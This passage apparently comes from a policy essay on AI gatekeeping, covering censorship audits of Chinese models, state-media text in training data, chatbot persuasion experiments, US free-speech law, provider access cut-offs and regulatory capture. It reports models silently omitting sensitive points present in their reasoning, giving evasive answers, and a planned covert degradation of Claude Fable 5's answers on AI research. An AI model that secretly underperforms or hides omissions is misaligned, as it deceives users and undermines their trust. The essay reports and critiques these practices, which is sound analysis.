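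American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. No Chinese regulator controls those models, so a refusal pattern alone can't prove state censorship. Liu and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in how often Chinese and American models refused harmful political requests in general, so the Chinese models stood out mainly for how they treated China.

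Chinese models also differ from one another. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims that embarrass the Chinese government, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. They phrased each request in four ways, all in English. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered with a post that kept the claim intact.

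| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

Z.ai is subject to the same laws as DeepSeek and Moonshot, yet its model treated criticism of China almost like any other subject. These laws evidently leave developers some discretion, at least over English answers that few people in China will read.

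### Omissions and the language of the question

Counting only refusals understates the control. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused fewer requests about China outright, but 23% of their political answers were evasive, compared with 2% in English. In the evasive answers, the models recommended official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was useless. Evasion is harder to notice than refusal because a user who gets a polite, incomplete answer may not realize that something is missing.

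Other audits also found models omitting information without saying so. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 rarely refused, but its final answers left out sensitive points that appeared in its reasoning, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some refusals or omissions in every group, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience.

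A model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. In November 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Testing only in English would have made the model look fairly open. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but its result fits the academic audits.

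### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A user who downloads an open-weight model avoids the provider's filters and account bans, but not the effects of the model's training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a filter in DeepSeek's app that can interrupt or overwrite an answer while the user is reading it. The downloaded model doesn't include that filter.

A downloaded copy still carries some censorship, however. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored but three American models treated as harmless. They found the same behaviour in the version people can download and run privately. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in 3% it openly refused. The collection includes only prompts that triggered censorship, so it can't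 be used to estimate how often users encounter it.

Quelle and colleagues could partly separate Moonshot's filtering from Kimi K3's own behavior, because the filter returned an error message when it blocked a prompt. It blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. Without those blocks, Kimi would still have complied only about a third of the time, compared with 88% for uncontroversial facts. Most of the restriction therefore came from the model itself, or from filters that leave no trace.

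Several groups retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it used to avoid, while keeping most of its other abilities. Smaller models trained on a Chinese model's output may also lose the censorship by accident. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model derived from it said the evidence showed they existed.

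Removing the influence completely seems to be harder. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance embedded in them. Just Security warns that even a locally run Chinese model carries party talking points, and that this is getting worse with every new model. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that trend, since it was about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model and less censored in English. Skilled developers can probably remove the refusals they know about, but a slant that nobody has thought to test for will stay in the model.

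### State media in other countries' models

A government can also influence models that it doesn't regulate, by filling the internet with text that developers collect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24% of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions contained matches. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

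The researchers tested the effect of such text by training a small open-weight model from Meta further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it described China as a democracy when the researchers asked whether the country was an autocracy, Fortune (2026) reported. Other Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect.

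Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its national language if the country had little press freedom.

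Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to propaganda, and the researchers accept that each of their results has other possible explanations. But the training experiment shows that the mechanism works, at least in a small model. It also shows that speech can become slanted without a gatekeeper deciding to slant it. In that case, the slant would come from the text developers collect from the internet, and a law against pressuring AI companies would not prevent it.

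### Whether a slanted chatbot changes minds

Control of a chatbot's answers matters more if those answers change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models that the researchers had told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

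A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, while reading a 200-word message written by the same model moved them by about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or about 4 points.

In these experiments, chatbots gained less than one point of persuasiveness from exploiting personal information, the tactic many people fear. Telling models to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

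Training specifically for persuasion helped too. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model of the time. Gatekeepers therefore have no monopoly on persuasive AI. Their distinctive advantage is the huge audience that already comes to them with questions.

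Changing people's support for a candidate is harder. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbot hardly affected people who already agreed with it, but could move voters on the other side by almost four points out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. That is more than political video advertisements usually achieve. About a third of the effect lasted for over a month, according to a summary of the paper.

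The title of a more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests even stronger persuasion. But in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the studies by Hackenburg and Lin, computational social scientist Lisa Argyle judged that the chatbots were effective persuaders, "although not extraordinarily" so.

The experiments differ from daily life in ways that could make the real effect smaller or larger. Participants had agreed to discuss politics, and those in Lin's study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia noted. Outside a study, most people would have to choose to have such a conversation, and they would also hear from friends, campaigns and the news. If one adult in 20 had a conversation that left a lasting effect of 4 points, average opinion would move by only 0.2 points. On the other hand, people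 may use the same chatbot every day for years, and they may be less guarded if they think it is neutral.

A smaller experiment tested something closer to hidden slant. In 2025 researchers led by Jillian Fisher at the University of Washington had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made some versions liberal and others conservative. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's position, even when it opposed their own party's. They probably had few firm opinions on such unfamiliar topics.

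None of these studies measured the effect of leaving things out, which is what most of the Chinese models did. Omission may work differently because it doesn't have to persuade anyone. A voter who never learns about a scandal can't hold it against the minister responsible. Pan and Xu expect omission to do the most harm to people who know little about a subject, since they turn to a chatbot for basic facts and are least likely to notice a gap.

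### How China controls what models say

China's government sets requirements for AI companies and leaves them to work out the technical details. Its 2023 rules for generative AI forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration required for a public launch, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

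Before a company launches a model, China's internet regulator reportedly expects it to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the model gives safe answers. The regulator also wants 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It continues to check compliance after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that one company had dropped questionable data sources and that others had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

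Control continues while people use the service. Pan and Xu found that some questions made Baidu's Ernie Bot end a conversation and erase it from the user's history. Chinese officials can therefore use all five points of control, and they can punish a company that misses something.

### What US officials have tried

American officials have less power over what models say, but they have tried to use it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "ideologically neutral". Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

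In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must put its principles into contracts and collect basic documents from suppliers, such as acceptable use rules and descriptions of the model. They may ask for more detail, including hidden instructions and filters, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Much of this would be useful whatever one thinks of the order's politics, because it lets customers see controls that are usually secret.

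Supporters argue that a government may insist on accurate tools, as any customer may. They can point to Google, which in 2024 paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people after the model produced historically inaccurate ones. Critics answer that the order itself isn't neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. Officials also decide whether a supplier has complied, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much a supplier can lose by disappointing them.

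The order covers only what the government buys. A company could comply cheaply by giving federal users their own hidden instructions. But if it changed the model's training instead, it might sell the same model to everyone to save money, and the order would then change what ordinary users read.

State officials have used consumer protection law to challenge what chatbots say. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might deceive consumers and demanded records about how the companies design their chatbots. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and it is hard to see how the state could prove it false. In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter vulnerable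 users or encourage their delusions. That complaint is closer to ordinary consumer protection, although both sets of letters relied on similar legal powers.

### Persuasion and coercion under US law

The First Amendment lets American officials criticise a company's speech and try to persuade it to change, but not threaten it into silence. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask the distributors what action they had taken. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court held that its notices amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

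In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same principle to pressure on a third party. The National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator had urged insurers to stop working with it and hinted that she would overlook their other violations if they did. The Court held that, if true, this violated the First Amendment. Judges consider what an official said, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A White House adviser who helps decide when a company may release its next model would have great power over the company, so even a polite request about a chatbot's answers might look coercive under this test.

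It is hard to prove that government pressure caused a company to restrict speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they couldn't show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The newspaper in the invented case would face the same difficulty, because it would know that its search tool had stopped working but not that an official had telephoned the developer.

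The developer knows about the call and could sue, but it may prefer to keep the official's goodwill. Anthropic's free speech claim against the Pentagon succeeded in one court largely because officials had spoken openly about their motives, and such a claim is much harder to win when officials keep their motives private.

Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech under the First Amendment, and if so, whose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts, but it left open whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

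If the law strongly protects a model's answers as its provider's speech, officials can't order the provider to flatter the president, but they also can't stop the provider's owner from making the model flatter a favourite candidate. Ball and Hackemann accept that the US Constitution would probably block government censorship orders, but warn that it might also protect private companies that manipulate their own models. Courts could instead protect users' right to receive information, which would restrain officials without protecting owners as strongly.

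### Whether alignment research helps censors

Developers use alignment methods to make a model refuse requests such as instructions for building a bomb. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same methods can make a model refuse to discuss a massacre, because they work regardless of the purpose. Better classifiers catch more dangerous requests and also more dissent. Ball and Hackemann think the danger is growing because people increasingly get information from AI, a few companies dominate the industry, and many countries are becoming less democratic.

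They don't want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards have already contributed to deaths. They define misuse fairly narrowly, as control that violates internationally recognised human rights or that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it.

The argument is right about the technology, and the Chinese audits and the Grok affair are good examples. It explains less well what makes censorship possible. Ernie Bot's filters would work with lists of banned words, and a government can also ban foreign models, as China has done. Better alignment methods mainly make censorship more precise. Liu and colleagues found that current models block far more than an authoritarian government theoretically needs to, which annoys users and draws attention to the restriction. A more precise method could block only the few answers that threaten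 the government, so hardly anyone would notice.

Every provider has to limit what its models say, as defenders of the AI companies can argue. Few people would want a chatbot that helps a stalker or encourages a suicidal teenager, but that doesn't justify every limit. Outsiders can test whether a provider applies a rule evenly by changing only the names in a request, as Liu and colleagues did. A provider that refuses to summarise leaked documents about one party should also refuse when they concern the other.

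Another reply is that users can switch to a rival. Many cheap alternatives exist, and one company would struggle to hide a well-known fact from people who can ask another company's model. Switching works best when a model openly refuses to answer, and does little about omissions that users never notice or restrictions that a government has pressed on every provider. Differences between models still help, because a journalist who asks five of them the same question may discover what one left out.

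One reply is that even restricted models may tell people more than older media did. Chinese censors had already suppressed many of the subjects Pan and Xu asked about, yet ChatGLM, an early Chinese model, refused only 10% of their questions and gave completely inaccurate answers to about 8%. A student in China could have learned more from it than from a newspaper, provided the public version was filtered no more strictly than the one the researchers tested. But ChatGLM dates from before the 2023 rules took effect, and the three later Chinese models in the study refused between 32% and 60% of the questions.

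## What restricted access does to research and new companies

A model that withholds information can mislead engineers as easily as voters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to weaken some of the model's answers about AI research without telling users. It dropped the secrecy within days but kept the restriction. Providers have also slowed other people's work more openly, by turning customers away, cutting them off or competing with them.

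### Weaker answers for rival developers

Anthropic described the policy on page 13 of a 319-page system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety. Classifiers would look for requests about building frontier models, such as how to design AI chips or spread a training run across many computers. When a request about hacking or biology triggered a classifier, Fable 5 openly handed it to an older model. Fable 5 would keep answering requests about AI development, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, under which Anthropic could modify the request, steer the model's internal calculations, or retrain a small part of the model.

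Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. The share would be lower for big AI labs, which presumably send far more requests than average.

A hidden restriction can do more damage than a refusal. If a model refuses a researcher's request, she can try another model or write the code herself. If it instead gives her a subtly poor design for a training system, she may build it, watch it fail and conclude that her idea was wrong.

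Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives a safety reason. The company worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets this as a worry about rivals, especially in China.

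*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that many researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow.

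Anthropic apologised the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it until they find a gap, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic now called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Users would see when a flagged request went to the older Opus 4.8, and programs that connected directly to Claude would receive a refusal with a reason.

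Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. He thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were commercial, to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, and that only the secrecy had been a serious mistake.

The restriction probably did rivals little harm at the time. Anthropic reported in the same system card that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's research progress, and a rival could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model. The harm would grow if models came to do most AI research, because a developer that kept the best one for its own use would have a much larger advantage.

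### Cut-offs and the ban on building rivals

A year earlier, Anthropic had cut supply to a much smaller company, Windsurf, which made a program that helps people write software. Many of Windsurf's customers used Claude through the program. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity that Windsurf bought directly, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf had to remove those models from its free plan, except for users who brought their own Anthropic accounts. It also offered Google's model at a 25% discount to ease the shortage.

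Anthropic cut much of Windsurf's access to Claude just after the press reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to its rival, and he also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf, and by 16 July every paying user had direct access to a newer Claude model. The timing supports Kaplan's account. Windsurf therefore lost much of its supply for about six weeks because of reports of a takeover that never happened.

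In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard practice and improved safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarks and safety tests.

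OpenAI did much the same a year later to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought. It was to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026). OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service (Slashdot, *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026). The two companies' leaders were also enemies, and Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial earlier in the year (Reuters, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026). Cursor was better prepared than Windsurf had been, because it already offered a model built with Musk's AI company.

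Bans on building rivals are common. OpenAI and Google also forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had threatened to cut off smaller search engines if they used its search index to power their own chatbots.

Anthropic's ban on any "competing product or service" could apply far beyond frontier labs, because AI companies keep launching new products. The start-up in the invented case sells contract-checking software. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool that reviews contracts, and shares in several legal-information companies fell sharply. A start-up like this can become its supplier's competitor without changing anything it does. Nothing suggests that Anthropic enforces the ban so broadly, but an investor might still hesitate to fund a company whose supplier could enforce it that way.

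Customers who aren't rivals can lose access too. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes complaints that Anthropic banned corporate accounts without warning and took Claude Code away from a paying subscriber within days. He asks whether a capacity shortage was the cause.

### Copying a model through its answers

Providers also restrict access to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI complained to US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*.

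In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, against people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the accusation covers more than 28.8 million conversations through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 conversations per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. If the accusation is right, a provider that looks at one account at a time will struggle to tell copying from ordinary work, so it has a reason to check who its customers are.

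Anthropic accepts that distillation is a "widely used and legitimate training method", but it objects to competitors using false accounts to get round its terms and regional restrictions.

Anthropic tightened its regional restrictions in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such organisations to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use distillation to compete with American companies. But the ban depends only on ownership, so a medical start-up in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company loses access to Claude even if it has never used distillation.

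Refusing to serve a country may also help its own AI companies. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and RTÉ reported that its absence had spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the Chinese government also blocks foreign chatbots and supports domestic developers.

### When a supplier sells its own applications

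*AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report published by Vanderbilt University, argues that model providers have an inherent conflict of interest because they supply models for other companies' applications while selling applications of their own. It proposes a neutrality rule, similar to the net neutrality rules that Tim Wu first suggested in 2003 to stop broadband companies from favouring some internet services over others.

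Anthropic's security product shows how the conflict can arise. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) says the model already powered Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and was available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Outside security companies that wanted to use Mythos 5.1 directly, with looser cyber safeguards, had to wait for a verification programme that would open "in the near future". Until then, Anthropic could sell a service based on the model's hacking skills and its competitors could not.

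Anthropic has a good safety argument for this order. Claude Security only looks for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review, while direct access to the model would let customers do much more. A neutrality rule that ignored this difference might force a provider either to sell a dangerous model to everyone or to keep a useful product off the market. The rule could instead require the provider to offer competitors the same limited service at the price its own product team pays.

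Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that university researchers may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models without large amounts of computing power. Free cloud credits from providers help, but they may steer researchers towards subjects that suit the donor's platform. Marciniak reviews other people's work to explain how this could happen, but does not measure how often it does.

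### Personal agents as the new gateway

AI companies may come to control new companies' access to customers as well as to models. Since the middle of 2026, the largest AI companies have released personal agents, which can shop, book travel and deal with government services on a user's behalf. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that businesses will have to go through a few of these agents to reach their customers. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the institute's argument.

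If most people let an agent choose their groceries, hotels and news, its owner could charge businesses high commissions or favour the ones that pay it. Suppose a new hotel makes €15 profit on each €100 booking. A 10% commission would take two-thirds of that profit. If the hotel refused to pay, the agent would send guests elsewhere, and they might never learn that the hotel existed.

Colville accepts that the danger is smaller if users can easily switch agents. He doubts they will be able to, because Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products people already use. He counts 29 such products for Google, including Gmail, Maps and Android. A rival's agent might be more capable but still less useful if it couldn't read the user's email.

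Today's platforms may also keep AI agents out. Amazon went to court over Comet, a Perplexity browser that can shop for its users, and argued that it put users' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute worries that agent makers will come to need good connections with large platforms more than a good product. Bostoen and Krämer examine the risk that platforms will shut agents out and the risk that agents will become gatekeepers. EU law may already help with the first risk because, according to *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, the Digital Markets Act requires the largest operating system providers to give other companies' agents the same access to a device's features as their own.

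ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* is more hopeful, arguing that AI may reshape competition and quickly make rules written for today's platforms outdated. For example, an agent that compares every shop could weaken Amazon. Colville wrote when mass-market agents were only a few months old, so his argument is a forecast based mainly on how earlier platforms behaved.

### What economists have measured

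Nobody seems to have measured how cutting off Windsurf, OpenAI or Chinese-owned firms affected innovation. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' daily output in Italy with that in other European countries. They first found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get round the block. In a later version, with over 36,000 programmers, they found that experienced programmers got less routine work done, but beginners briefly produced more and better code. A short ban evidently did little lasting harm in 2023, when the models were far weaker and programmers relied on them much less.

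Longer restrictions have done more damage in biology. Around 2001, the company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and sold access to the data under contracts that limited its use. The restriction on each gene lasted two years at most. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) compared these genes with ones that had always been public. Later research and product development was 20–30% lower for Celera's genes, and the gap was still there years after anyone could use them freely. This suggests that giving trusted partners early access to AI could do lasting harm even if the restriction is temporary.

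The form of control seems to matter, though. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research, possibly because patent holders have to publish what they discovered. A hosted model is more like Celera's database, since its owner sells access and keeps the contents secret.

Opening up a research tool can also change what people study. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms for academics who wanted to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers that built on these mice with papers that built on other mice. Research with the newly accessible mice increased, mostly because scientists took it in more varied directions.

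Cheap access helps new companies too, even when a very large company provides it. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, investors backed more first-time founders in the industries that benefited most from it, and gave each company less money at first, according to *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018) by Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf. Those start-ups depended on Amazon for access, but Amazon wanted their business, and most customers of AI companies are in the same position now.

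Studies of dominant companies disagree more. In *Kill Zone*, Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2020) studied nine large acquisitions of software companies by Google and Facebook. They found that venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% over the next three years, compared with the rest of the software industry. Their explanation is that customers won't bother to try a newcomer if they expect the dominant platform to buy it and absorb its features. But nine acquisitions are a small sample. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022) studied several hundred acquisitions by five large technology companies and found that investment rose for a few months afterwards.

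Google's own apps have had mixed effects on other Android developers. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) found that developers who faced competition from Google improved the threatened apps less and raised those apps' prices, but put more effort into other apps. But Jens Foerderer and colleagues (2018) studied 6,620 apps and found that rival photo apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update when Google launched its photo app in 2015. The launch seems to have drawn attention to photo apps in general.

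All these developers could still use Android after Google became their competitor, while Windsurf lost access to the models its customers wanted. The Android studies are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a supplier both competes with a customer and cuts it off. The biology studies are better evidence about lost access, although someone who loses access to a model can often switch to another, which isn't possible with a gene.

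### Companies that work for the state

China's facial recognition industry has not stagnated while serving the state, contrary to what critics of gatekeeping often expect of such companies. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped them suppress later protests.

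The suppliers also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The researchers found no sign that AI companies without contracts suffered.

Data seems to be part of the explanation. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras and places with few. The state controlled access to government data, and companies that gained access to more of it went on to develop more commercial software. In a 2024 study of Chinese government investment funds, some of the same researchers found that the funds backed AI companies with weaker records than those private investors chose, but the companies grew quickly and private investors often followed.

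In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti studied Italian companies that employed local politicians. These companies were more likely to survive and hired more people, but they did not become more productive. Companies also tended to employ more politicians and file fewer patents per worker as they rose to the top of their markets.

The difference may lie in what the state wanted. Chinese police needed a product that barely existed and gave companies the data to build it, while Italian companies probably used politicians to get through bureaucracy and protect their position. An American company on a list of trusted partners could behave in either way, because early access might help it build better products or simply spare it from competing on equal terms.

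*AI-tocracy* refutes the idea that state alignment always slows innovation. But it can't show how much China would have innovated under a freer system, and it counts software rather than measuring its value to the public. Its evidence also comes from companies that helped the police suppress protest, so the additional innovation did not clearly benefit Chinese citizens.

### What exclusivity pays for

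Developers need some control over access to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns an extra $500 million a month until a rival matches it. The developer breaks even after six months. If distillation lets the rival catch up in three months, the developer loses $1.5 billion. Investors may then refuse to fund the next model, which would leave researchers and start-ups with no new model to use.

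This is the usual argument for patents, and it gives providers a fair reason to fight large-scale copying. It is less convincing as a defence of broad bans on competing products, because a start-up that sells contract-checking software brings revenue to its supplier. The threat of copying has also not stopped investment so far. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing even though open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only a few months.

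Early access for selected organisations also has documented benefits, such as the repairs Mozilla made to Firefox with Mythos Preview. But the number of repairs doesn't show how many the same engineers would have made with an older model, or how many attacks the repairs prevented.

Economists could learn more by comparing companies that received a model early with similar companies that had to wait. They could look at successful attacks, new products and investment in each group, much as Williams compared Celera's genes with public ones. But they would first need to see the US government's secret list of trusted partners.

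## Regulatory capture, democratic oversight and the checks that could work

The public, as well as economists, needs to see the government's list of trusted partners, because without it outsiders can't tell whether officials chose the partners to protect the public or to please powerful companies. Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves. Capture makes abuse by gatekeepers harder to correct, because the officials who should stop the abuse depend on the companies involved.

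### How officials come to depend on the companies

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or any other dishonesty. An official might have to decide whether a new model is too good at hacking to go on general sale. The company that built the model understands it far better than she does, so she asks what a sensible test would be, and the company suggests one it already runs. No law makes the company show her the model, so she avoids demands it might refuse. Her final rule requires a secure testing site, a compliance team and staff with security clearances. A large developer has all of these, but a start-up with twelve employees has none and can't compete. The official can say she has regulated the industry, but her rule has also removed one of the company's competitors.

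The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want to be regulated because a government can keep newcomers out and a private company usually can't. Luigi Zingales, who co-wrote the "kill zone" study, added in 2017 that market power and political influence can reinforce each other. In his account, market power gives a company both the money to influence politics and profits worth protecting, and political influence then brings rules that increase its market power. Akimitsu applies this argument to the AI supply chain.

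Trying to influence regulation can cost an AI company very little relative to its revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. That is less than three hours' revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. If a new model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's sales, a rule that delayed its launch by 30 days would postpone about $550 million of revenue, so a donation many times larger could still be a good investment.

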